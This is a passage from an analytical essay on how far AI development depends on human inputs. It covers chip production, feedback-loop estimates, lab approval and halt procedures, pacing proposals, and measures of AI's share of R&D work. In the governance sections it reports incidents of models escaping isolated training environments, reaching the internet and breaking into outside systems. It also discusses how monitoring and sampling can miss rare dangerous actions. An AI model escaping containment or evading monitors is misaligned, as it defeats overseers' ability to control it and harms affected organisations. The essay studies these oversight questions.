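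The machines are even harder to make. One EUV lithography machine weighs 180 tons, more than the lunar factory's entire 100-ton seed. Freitas and Merkle based their ratio of 35,000 to 1 on a chip-making machine of only several tons. They calculated that it would take 24 days to make its own weight in chips, at one chip a minute. A real fab contains hundreds or thousands of machines, none of which could make a chip alone.

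Production capacity for the most advanced chips currently grows by about 14% a year. The engineer estimates that an AI doing every office job at ten times human speed would raise that rate to between 16.8% and 18.2%, even with capable humanoid robots. Capacity doubles in 5.3 years at 14% and in just over four at 18.2%.

The engineer gives several reasons for such a small effect:

- Assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine including its installation, and ASML's suppliers need time to expand too.
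- A new fab takes two to four years to build. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and some faults in equipment appear only after weeks of running.
- Fabs at the leading edge have historically needed one to two years to raise their yield, the share of chips that work. A change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and no simulation predicts all such effects, so engineers have to process real wafers and see what goes wrong.

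The point about yield is the strongest, because faster analysis doesn't shorten the months that a wafer spends in the fab. But a fab can process many wafers at once with different settings, and an AI that chose those settings well might need fewer rounds. The growth estimate is weaker. The engineer calls it a guess and applies it to the next two or three years, when nearly all the equipment in use would be what companies have already ordered. The estimate also measures production capacity, so it would leave out any gain from designing better chips for the same fabs.

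### Buildings, repairs and power

Construction robots work on narrow tasks so far. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* describes a robot from DEWALT and August Robotics that drills holes in floors for racks and cables. In a pilot for a large cloud company, it drilled more than 90,000 holes, up to 10 times faster than traditional methods, and got 99.97% of them right, which would leave about 27 bad holes. The makers report that it saved about 80 weeks over 10 projects, or eight weeks per building. These are the makers' own figures, but the saving is plausible because many later jobs, which people still do, have to wait for the holes.

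Robots that look after servers are at an earlier stage. Meta is testing machines from three companies for swapping network cables, restarting servers, reseating hardware and cutting power, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that Meta has already deployed a simpler robot, a mechanical finger that presses power buttons. The headline figure of 80% of human work comes from one worker's worry that robots could replace that share of technicians. Meta has also started a program to train thousands of people a year in electrical and mechanical work, according to Techstrong.it, which suggests that the company doesn't expect robots to take over data center construction soon.

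SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that data-center power currently constrains OpenAI more than money or floor space does. 100,000 Jalapeño chips, each rated at 700 watts, could draw 70 megawatts before counting memory servers, networks and cooling. A lab with a fixed power supply can do more work by using more efficient chips. If Jalapeño's 50 to 90% gain in work per watt held for a lab's own models, the lab could do that much more work with the same power. AI that improves chips can therefore reduce the need for new power plants.

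AI can't replace the people who run existing power systems. Automatic controls balance supply and demand from minute to minute, but people repair lines after storms, deliver fuel and fix generators. Solar panels with batteries would need the least attention, but people would still have to make and install them.

### Three feedback loops

If AI took over all this work, better AI could lead to more and better chips, which could lead to better AI. Forethought's research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) distinguishes three such loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods and other programs. In the chip-technology loop, it does the research and design work of companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

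A loop can run without people and still slow down. To find out whether it would accelerate, Forethought asks how many times a loop's output doubles when its cumulative input doubles, and calls this number r. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and the system reinvests 2 of them. Its input grows by 1%. Once the input has doubled to 400, there are three possibilities:

- If r = 1, output doubles to 40, the system reinvests 4, and growth stays at 1%.
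- If r = 2, output doubles twice, to 80. The system reinvests 8, and growth rises to 2%.
- If r is below 1, output less than doubles and growth falls below 1%.

In general, each doubling of the input takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. r can't stay above 1 forever, because every technology eventually approaches physical limits.

| Loop | Forethought's estimate of r | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration | Typical delay before an improvement pays off |
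|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | About 50% | Minutes for a small test, months for a large training run |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | About 65% | More than a year from first design to use |
| Chip production | Robustly above 1 | About 80% | Two to four years for a fab, then time to raise its yield |

The delays in the last column come from the evidence on training, Jalapeño and fabs, not from Forethought's note. Some fabs take less time to build. DigiTimes reports that a new one in Singapore took 22 months. OpenAI finished Jalapeño's layout in nine months, but it still had to manufacture and test the chip, which it planned to deploy by the end of 2026.

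For software, Forethought uses historical estimates of how much research effort improved efficiency. These range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems, with image recognition at 1.4. After adjustments, including one for the limited compute available for experiments, the central estimate in the note is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range is consistent with both strong acceleration and a rapid slowdown, so "about 50%" seems fair.

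For chip technology, past data suggest that r is about 5 when all the inputs to hardware research grow together. If human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, increasing it alone gives an r of 3. Better chips let a lab train more intelligent models as well as run more copies, which might double r to 6. Forethought lowers this estimate to about 4 because easy improvements run out, and accepts that r may be lower still as chips approach the limits of current technology.

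The argument for chip production is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which gives r = 1. Any improvement in the robots raises r further. Raw materials could become harder to extract, but innovation has more than made up for this in the past. The lunar factory's designers also assumed constant doubling, and they too had to assume machines that could do all the physical work.

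Forethought adds the r values when loops run together, so two loops that would each slow down alone could accelerate jointly. For example, 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chip technology add up to 1.2. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for those two loops combined and 90% for all three. If the loops' chances were independent, at least one of the first two would succeed 82.5% of the time. Forethought's lower figure makes sense because neither software nor chips would improve quickly if extra intelligence turned out not to help much with research.

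Forethought applies the word "virtual" to chip technology as well as software. Circuit design is virtual work, but developing a new manufacturing process isn't, since the engineers have to run wafers. The step from 5 to 3 assumes that doubling the thinking always increases progress by the same proportion, even if the number of experiments stays the same. That seems unlikely with a thousand times as many researchers and the same fabs. The chip-technology loop probably depends on the chip-production loop more than the separate estimates suggest.

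The delays also matter because r measures whether a loop gets faster, not how fast it starts. Suppose the software loop has r = 1.2 and its first doubling takes six months, while chip production has r = 2 and its first doubling takes four years. Chip production is far more certain to accelerate, but if the software loop's r held steady, it would finish ten doublings in 35 months, before chip production finished its first. This assumes that the lab can run enough experiments on the chips it already has, which is disputed.

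Forethought also sets aside regulation and other human obstacles, and describes its note as rough. A more basic limitation is that its probabilities apply only once AI has fully automated the work, so they don't indicate when robots will be able to do jobs such as replacing a pump in a fab.

### Living on the chips already installed

A software loop doesn't need new chips to start, since the labs already have very large numbers of them. It needs enough of them to keep working. If a fraction f of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is:

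(1 − f)^t

Meta's 2024 report on training Llama 3 includes failure data for hardware that is now old. Over 54 days, a run on 16,384 Nvidia chips had 419 unexpected interruptions, including 148 from faulty chips and 72 from their attached memory. Those 220 faults amount to 1.3% of the chips, or about 9% a year. The rate of permanent loss was probably lower, because a chip that interrupts a run may work again after a reset. The table therefore includes a lower rate, and a higher one for aging equipment.

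| Years without replacements | f = 3% | f = 9% | f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 91% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 83% | 64% |
| 3 | 91% | 75% | 51% |
| 5 | 86% | 62% | 33% |
| 10 | 74% | 39% | 11% |

If 9% of chips failed each year, just over half would still work after seven years. A lab with 100,000 chips in use would lose 9,000 in the first year, so 20,000 spares would keep it at full strength for a little over two years.

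Better software can also make up for lost chips. If 9% of chips fail each year, training methods need to become only about 10% more efficient a year to keep the lab's effective capacity constant. Gains on large models may be smaller than the 32-fold speedup in the public training competition, but they would have to be far smaller to fall below 10% a year.

The formula is optimistic because it treats each failure as separate. A broken cooling system or transformer can stop thousands of working chips at once. In Meta's run, automated systems handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual work, but software can only move a job to another server if the building still has power. Repair is therefore the physical work that a software loop needs most urgently. If every technician and grid worker left tomorrow, the first serious failure of power or cooling would probably end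 the run long before the loss of individual chips did.

Chips were a light import for the lunar factory, whose other equipment did the replicating, but they are the main productive equipment in AI development. A lab that wants ten times as much compute has to obtain ten times as many chips or much better ones. Imports are manageable for a lab that only wants to maintain its capacity, but they become a large and continuing human input if it wants to grow.

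The importance of chips, electricity and construction depends on what counts as part of AI development. If only a lab's software work counts, chips are an outside supply, and the lab could produce several successor systems on the chips it already has if software improvements were enough. In that case, AI's lack of judgment about research or evaluation would stop the loop sooner than a lack of new chips. If chip manufacturing also counts, the physical work becomes decisive. Even if AI designed every chip and chose every setting in every fab, the system would still depend on the people who assemble lithography machines, maintain the fabs and build the power supply.

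## Money, permission and the decision to train or deploy

A large training run needs money for thousands of chips and somebody's permission to use them. People supply both because they own something or hold an office, whether or not a model could decide better. This authority is much easier to hand over than the job of maintaining a fab. How long AI development keeps needing people for money and permission therefore depends on how much of this authority they choose to keep, as well as on what models can do.

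### From the budget to the off switch

A lab makes at least five decisions on the way from a budget to a public release, and at any point it can make a sixth, which is to stop. The last column shows the result of the removal test, in which the people responsible leave and nobody takes over.

| Decision | Who makes it | Rule or check | If nobody makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding a run | The lab's leaders, with money from investors and customers | Budgets and contracts | The run never starts |
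| Allocating compute | The lab's leaders | Company priorities | Current projects keep their chips |
| Starting or continuing a run | The lab's leaders | At OpenAI, early guidelines on safety documentation | A new run doesn't start |
| Using the model inside the company | The lab's leaders | At OpenAI, a review of the model and its safeguards | The model stays in isolation |
| Releasing the model | The lab's leaders | At OpenAI, a further review, plus California and EU law | The public doesn't get the model |
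| Halting work | Security staff or software | Monitoring and a central off switch | Work continues unless software stops it |

Outsiders know least about the first two decisions, although Anthropic has started to publish measurements of how it allocates compute. The rules for training are recent and provisional. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats that as a goal, because new abilities make it hard to reason about models as rigorously as about aircraft or nuclear plants.

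OpenAI had already once withheld permission to train. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was pausing frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about how the model behaved, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*.

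OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, is the fullest public account of the later decisions. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes three stages. In research, the model works in an isolated environment under constant monitoring. In internal deployment, staff use it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. In external deployment, the public can use it. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. An internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

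The review before a company's staff can use a new model matters most for whether AI development could run without human inputs, because a model can help build its successor without being released to the public. OpenAI calls the start of staff use a major change in risk. For this review, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and replays records of past coding work to see how the model tends to behave.

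The law regulates release more closely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, covers models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Some of OpenAI's internal practices go further than the law. For example, GPT-6 Astra needed stronger safeguards because it was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

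### Two and a half hours, then 35 seconds

An incident at OpenAI on September 20 shows how long a halt can take. An agent practicing search tasks found a gap in the network settings of its training environment and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The work stopped after 2.5 hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

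A central system called Control Room can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. That doesn't include the time a person takes to decide. In September, most of the delay came after a person had started investigating, so a faster shutoff would have helped only if the jobs were hard to stop.

OpenAI has also given software part of the authority to halt work. Monitoring alerts the security staff and automatically stops the work if it finds that a model in training has reached the internet. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop producing output. Only people have the authority to restart work, so if all of OpenAI's staff left, the automatic stops would eventually bring research to a standstill.

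### When approval stops being a real input

A release requires somebody's approval, so the person who approves it is a human input. An agent that is already working continues unless somebody stops it, so its work doesn't depend on the people monitoring it, although their ability to stop it may be vital for safety.

Labs have a strong incentive to let agents proceed unless someone stops them, instead of making them wait for approval. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If that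 output doubled, reading it would take the whole week.

So people read a selection. Suppose they read a random one in every thousand sessions, and a certain fault appears in k of them. The chance that they see it at least once is:

1 − 0.999^k

Someone who reads one in every 1,000 sessions at random has a 63% chance of seeing a fault that appears in 1,000 sessions, and a 0.1% chance of seeing one that appears in a single session. Random reading therefore finds common habits but usually misses the rare action that might matter most. A monitor that picks out suspicious sessions does much better, but then the person sees only what the monitor has selected. When OpenAI staff use Codex, the company's coding agent, a program called Auto-Review judges by default which actions look risky and returns those to the user. If Auto-Review misses a dangerous action, the user has no chance to refuse it.

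Approval remains a real input as long as the person could plausibly refuse and the refusal would hold. The person needs enough information and time to recognize a bad case, and the system must be unable to go ahead after a refusal. In July, without anyone's approval, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, compromised the company's research infrastructure, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The risk of a system acting without permission is one reason OpenAI relies on isolation during training and doesn't yet trust alignment alone.

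Outside assessors can improve the information used to make an approval decision. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work by four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that have begun to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their findings may change a decision, but evaluating a safeguard is not the same as authorizing a release.

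Labs sometimes refuse to approve work, which is the best evidence that their approval is still a real check. In August and September, OpenAI stopped work that its systems were technically able to continue. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment, and has paused general releases of new frontier models. A record with no refusals would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that every proposal was sound or that nobody was checking carefully.

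People make these decisions partly by choice, but also because the decisions require judgment that AI can't yet reliably supply. Dividing compute among projects takes research taste, and AI is still weak at that. Deciding on a release means interpreting safety tests that models may recognize as tests, and nobody has a reliable method for doing so. If a board gave agents all of its authority now, the legal obstacle would disappear, but the decisions would probably get worse. Better models could supply the judgment, but only people can give them the authority to use it.

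### Customers and investors

People outside a lab decide whether to fund it, so the lab can't delegate that decision to AI. AI can do much of the work of earning money. Wilmers and colleagues found that as agents spread through Anthropic, the company closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. But a lab still needs customers who want its product and investors who expect a return.

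Cash in the bank works like the asteroid robots' stock of vitamins, which hides the dependence until it runs out. If revenue and spending stay constant, a lab that spends more than it earns can continue for:

months = cash / (monthly spending − monthly revenue)

A hypothetical lab with $30 billion in cash that spends $4 billion a month and earns $3 billion can run for 30 months before its cash runs out. If monthly revenue falls by a third, to $2 billion, the cash lasts 15 months. If revenue holds steady but a bigger training run raises monthly spending to $6 billion, it lasts 10. A lab that is growing quickly can therefore depend more on investors than one that isn't growing, even if its customers are loyal.

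Investors can change their minds quickly. AI-related shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and on November 5 the Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5% in a day. Reuters reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the midterm elections would slow data center construction. A lower share price makes it more expensive for a lab to raise new money, though it doesn't reduce the cash the lab already has. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and dipped below their initial price of $83 the following week. To raise $10 billion, the company would have to sell about 120 million new shares at $83, or about 101 million at $98.85, the price they reached on November 30.

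Funding shrank that autumn but didn't stop. Anthropic's debut broke records two weeks after the Nasdaq's one-day fall. If a lab already has cash and chips, a fall in share prices is more likely to threaten the training run after next than the one in progress.

Investors may also influence how much checking a lab does, because delays put their returns at risk. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites investor pressure as a reason labs struggle to slow down. Yet Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning it announced its delays. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors objected to the delays.

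### Proposals to keep the loop open

Some of the people building these systems want to require human decisions even where AI no longer needs them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for legislation to that effect in an essay from November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The essay instead proposes five rules for frontier labs, which Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarizes:

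- A lab would assess the risks each time it started training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside labs with access like an employee's.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before helping to improve the next one.
- Labs could not train or deploy models past certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security.

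These rules would cover training and internal use, which current law largely leaves to the companies. The fourth rule is aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A simple calculation shows what such a wait would do. Suppose the old model and its human colleagues would need D days to produce a successor, and the new model would do the same work s times as fast. If the new model has to wait W days, and W is less than D, the time to the successor is:

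W + (D − W)/s

The table uses D = 120.

| Speed with the new model (s) | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 100 days | 102 days | 110 days | 115 days |
| 2 times | 60 days | 67 days | 90 days | 105 days |
| 10 times | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days | 93 days |

The wait slows development slightly when each model is only a little more useful than the last, and greatly once models do most of the work, which is sensible for a speed limit. But the limit has a gap, because the old model can keep working during the wait. If it became fast enough to build a successor in less than W days, the successor would arrive before the wait ended.

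Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of this wait, weeks after announcing that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. During the wait, staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. This exemption makes sense, but it would be hard to enforce in a law covering every lab, because an agent that finds out why a training run is going wrong may improve both the model's safety and its ability.

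According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew and people's own abilities improved. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI does not specify where the threshold lies or what would count as passing.

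OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection is especially serious because reinforcement learning can make a model far better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab could therefore stay within the limit while its agents took over more of its research.

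More than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. The signatories want countries to work together on technical methods and institutions that could control how fast frontier AI advances. Governments could build these before agreeing on when to use them to slow development.

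### Competition and regulatory capture

Competition is the most obvious obstacle, because a lab that waits alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. Amodei concedes that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the essay's description of even a six-week delay as "very substantial". Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one it recommends for everybody. One would expect this from a company that thinks waiting is worthwhile only if its rivals wait too, although it looks inconsistent.

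A law could solve that problem within the United States but not between countries. By the formula above, W(1 − 1/s), a wait of 60 to 90 days delays each successor by 30 to 45 days if new models double the speed of research. With two generations a year, American labs would lose two to three months annually to competitors that didn't wait. Amodei says their lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, so this is a serious loss. If new models made research ten times faster, the loss would be about four to five months. The competitive objection to the wait and the safety argument for it therefore both get stronger as the loop closes. International coordination would ease this conflict, and Amodei wants the United States to pursue it with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports.

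David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The charge has some merit, because leading labs already have large safety teams and relationships with the likely testers. A newer company approaching the frontier would have to build both before it could compete. But the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would restrict Anthropic and its largest rivals first. Much would depend on who set the thresholds and licensed the testers. Even a self-serving proposal can reduce a real danger, so the charge is a better argument for independent regulators than for having no rule.

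Support for slowing down has been uneven. Parekh writes that when Amodei first called for it in September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, as did Elon Musk. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the labs their chips, disagreed, and Washington called the idea a hoax. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the November proposals got a cool reception outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh notes, and many members want stricter rules. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation, and argues that Congress should aim for light rules. Amodei calls Anthropic's waiting period an experiment, and until a law passes, the company can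 end it whenever it likes.

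## Measuring the share of the work that AI does

A rule that slows AI development as AI takes over more of it needs a measure of AI's share of the work. Grades for single tasks aren't enough, because a lab does hundreds of kinds of task and somebody has to decide how to combine the grades. Anthropic published a combined figure in September 2026, reporting that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February.

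### How Anthropic's index works

The figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's automation levels, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (AI works alone). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology news site, describes how the company built it:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
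2. It sorted them into 542 nodes at different levels of detail, of which 378 are the finest categories.
3. Claude investigated how the company does this work and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, assigned the automation levels.

In August, about 26% of the work was at level 4, where AI completes most of a task and a person supervises. More than 90% was at level 3 ("AI collaborates") or above, and none was at level 5. So at least 64% was at level 3, and the average level was between 2.96 and 3.26.

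The headline figure rose so fast partly because work counts as led by AI only once it reaches level 4. If a quarter of the work moves from level 3 to level 4, the average level rises by only 0.25, but the share that AI leads rises from zero to 25%. The change still matters to the people doing that work, who go from directing each step to making a request and checking the result.

Sampling error can't explain much of the rise, because with 15,000 randomly chosen tasks, the standard error of a 26% share is less than half a percentage point. Grouping tasks into categories is a bigger source of error, since each of the finest categories covers about 40 sampled tasks on average. If a category gets a single grade, "debugging" might count as led by AI even though people still handle the hardest tenth of the bugs.

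Epoch AI's ratings are a rougher version of the same exercise, because its researchers drew up their task list from published work and brainstorming, whereas Anthropic started from records of what its staff and agents had done. In June, Epoch AI had proposed a similar approach, sorting labs' internal usage logs into categories such as "deciding what experiment to run next". It wanted such data because forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, such as compute or benchmark scores. Anthropic's index avoids that problem, but it describes only one company.

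### Three totals from the same five tasks

To turn grades into a share, give each task a weight w, and let a be 1 if AI leads the task and 0 if it doesn't:

share led by AI = sum of (w × a) / sum of w

The result can depend more on the weights than on the grades. One example, with invented numbers, is a small research project with five tasks. Hours are the time a person would need for each task without AI, and importance is a manager's estimate of how much the task contributes to the project's success.

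| Task | Level | Hours | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the training code | 4 | 50 | 15% |
| Monitoring the runs | 4 | 30 | 10% |
| Charting the results | 4 | 5 | 5% |
| Judging the results | 2 | 10 | 30% |
| Choosing the problem | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| **Share led by AI** | **60% by count** | **85%** | **30%** |

Counting tasks is the simplest method, but the result depends on how the work is divided. If AI leads three tasks out of five, its share is 60%. Splitting one of those three, "writing the training code", into four tasks raises the share to 75%, because AI then leads six out of eight. Measuring by hours avoids this problem, but the result depends on which hours are counted. Suppose AI has cut the staff time needed for the three tasks it leads from 85 hours to 7, and for the other two from 15 to 13. AI's share is 85% by the hours the tasks used to take, but only 35% (7 out of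 20) by the hours people spend now, because a task counts for less the more time AI saves on it.

Importance is the measure closest to what an auditor wants to know, but it is also the most subjective. A related difficulty, as Epoch AI acknowledges, is that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over to set off runaway progress.

News reports on the index don't make clear which kind of total the 26% is. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) calls it a share of "work" and the 90% figure a share of "tasks", without explaining the weights. In a separate study of AI's effects on the labor market, Anthropic averaged across the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time they take, then across occupations, weighted by how many people work in them. The choice of weights can make a large difference. People used Anthropic's Claude.ai chatbot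 for more than 3,000 kinds of task, but Anthropic found that the ten most common, about 0.3% of the list, made up 24% of conversations.

Anthropic's published figures for 2026 give very different answers depending on what is counted:

| What is counted | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Lines of merged code, May | More than 80% |
| Hours worked by employees and interactive agents, whole company, August | About 86% |
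| Compute for AI R&D, one week in July | At most about half went to AI-led work |
| AI R&D work that Claude leads, August | 26% |
| AI R&D work that Claude does alone, August | None |

The 86% follows from the ratio of six agent hours to each employee hour. The limit on compute follows from two figures in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a post on a Korean software forum. Safety research used 6% of the compute for all AI R&D and 12% of the compute for AI-led R&D. AI-led work therefore used at most half of the total, because otherwise its safety research alone would have used more than 6% of the total.

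These numbers are compatible because Claude can write nearly all the code for a task that a person still directs closely, which puts the task at level 3. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of the value it adds. One guess, from a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, is that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would get less than twice as much done, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

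### Why a high share can hide a missing input

Any weighted total treats tasks as if more of one could make up for less of another. That works for some purposes, because a lab that saves 50 hours of coding can use them for something else. But faster coding can't replace a decision about which problem to work on, and if nobody makes that decision, the other four tasks in the example produce nothing useful.

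AI development could score 100% on Anthropic's headline measure and still depend on people, because a person supervises every task at level 4. If 99% of the 378 most detailed categories reached level 5, about four would still need people.

People do only a small part of the work of monitoring Anthropic's agents. According to IT之家, software checks the agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Other software reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read the 50 or so with the highest priority.

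Software does 99.95% of the reviewing, measured by the number of flagged transcripts. If the human reviewers left, the blocking and flagging would continue, but nobody would deal with the 50 transcripts that the software ranked as most serious. Whether the next model would be worse depends on what those transcripts contain, which a percentage can't show. A better audit would publish the total along with a list of the tasks that stop when a person leaves.

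### A list that changes as AI takes over

Automation also changes what work a company does, which is why a commenter on Redwood Research's blog called "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure.

In Anthropic's 2025 staff survey, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Leaving out that extra work, about 16% of the total, reduces Claude's share to 52% of what remains. So some of the 60% reflects additional work rather than existing tasks that moved from people to AI.

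New tasks can also go to people. Anthropic's employees now do what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work": building tools to see what their agents are doing and monitoring the agents' output. Hardly anyone needed to do this when Claude only supplied snippets of code.

Suppose a lab has ten equally weighted tasks, and over six months the number that AI leads rises from two to five. The final share depends on what happens to the list:

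- If the list stays fixed, AI leads 5 tasks out of 10, or 50%.
- If agents make ten small extra jobs worth doing and lead nine of them, AI leads 14 out of 20, or 70%.
- If the lab adds five kinds of supervision that people do, AI leads 5 out of 15, or 33%.

AI has taken over the same set of old tasks in all three cases. Economists have a similar problem when they measure inflation, because people change what they buy. A fixed shopping list goes out of date, but an updated one mixes changes in prices with changes in habits. Statisticians often calculate inflation both ways and compare the results. A lab could do the same by rating each new month's work against both the old task list and the current one. The difference between the two results would show how much of the change came from new work.

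The new supervisory tasks deserve the most attention when assessing closure. Some may be temporary, like the memos people write only because they can't read everything. Others may be vitamin inputs that went unnoticed because engineers used to check code as they wrote it.

### Time, people and money

Some measures don't require grading tasks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed a set of these, including the four in the table. The last column lists other possible causes of the same change.

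| Measure | Possible sign of automation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less time writing code, more time checking results | New rules that require more checking |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people for the same output | The lab drops some projects |
| How the lab divides its compute | More goes to agents doing research | Agents become more wasteful |
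| Capital share of AI R&D spending | Spending shifts from staff to equipment | Chips become more expensive |

Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures of automation together, because each has weaknesses that the others can make up for. They consider headcount, compute and the capital share fairly easy for a company to record. Tracking researchers' time takes more work, though outside groups could help by writing the software.

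The capital share is the proportion of spending that goes to things like chips instead of people. It can change even when the amount of work AI does stays the same. For example, a lab that spends $9 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff has a capital share of 90%. If it doubles its compute budget for a bigger training run, the share rises to about 95%. If a bidding war doubles salaries instead, the share falls to 82%.

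The second case shows why spending is worth tracking. Labs pay more for inputs that they need and can't easily replace. If AI takes over most of the engineering while pay soars for the few people who choose research directions, a count of tasks will show rising automation, but the payroll will point to the human input that AI hasn't replaced. Rising pay isn't proof that AI can't do the work, since labs may be competing for reputation, but it would help an auditor decide where to look.

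Chan and colleagues also propose recording what AI systems have permission to do and how often companies use them for high-stakes decisions. These records would help separate tasks that AI can't do from tasks it isn't allowed to do, a distinction the index doesn't make. As EconoTimes points out, the index records how people and Claude divide the work, not how good Claude is at research. Two labs with the same model could get different scores because one requires more approvals.

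### When a lab measures itself

Claude supplies the evidence for Anthropic's index and also assigns the grades. Using a separate judge removes one conflict of interest, but both models may overlook the same things. The records could also overstate Claude's share of the work, because an agent logs everything it does, while a researcher may settle a project's direction in an unrecorded conversation. A judge reading the files could then see thousands of steps by Claude and miss the researcher's decision that led to them.

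People who know the work could test this fairly easily by grading a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's grades. If AI really led 26% of the tasks, a sample of 100 would usually give a figure between 17% and 35%, which is precise enough to expose a large bias. Comparing the two sets of grades task by task would also show whether Claude consistently graded too high. 박정환's requirements for verifying the index include a check of the judge by outsiders or another company's model, and a method that all labs share.

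Anthropic's commercial interests are harder to correct for because they could bias the score either way. A high score helps sell Claude and supports Amodei's argument that AI development needs a speed limit, but it also invites regulation and makes the company's own pace look more dangerous. The finding that nothing has reached level 5 is somewhat easier to trust, since a company that wanted to impress investors could have stretched the definition to include one or two routine tasks.

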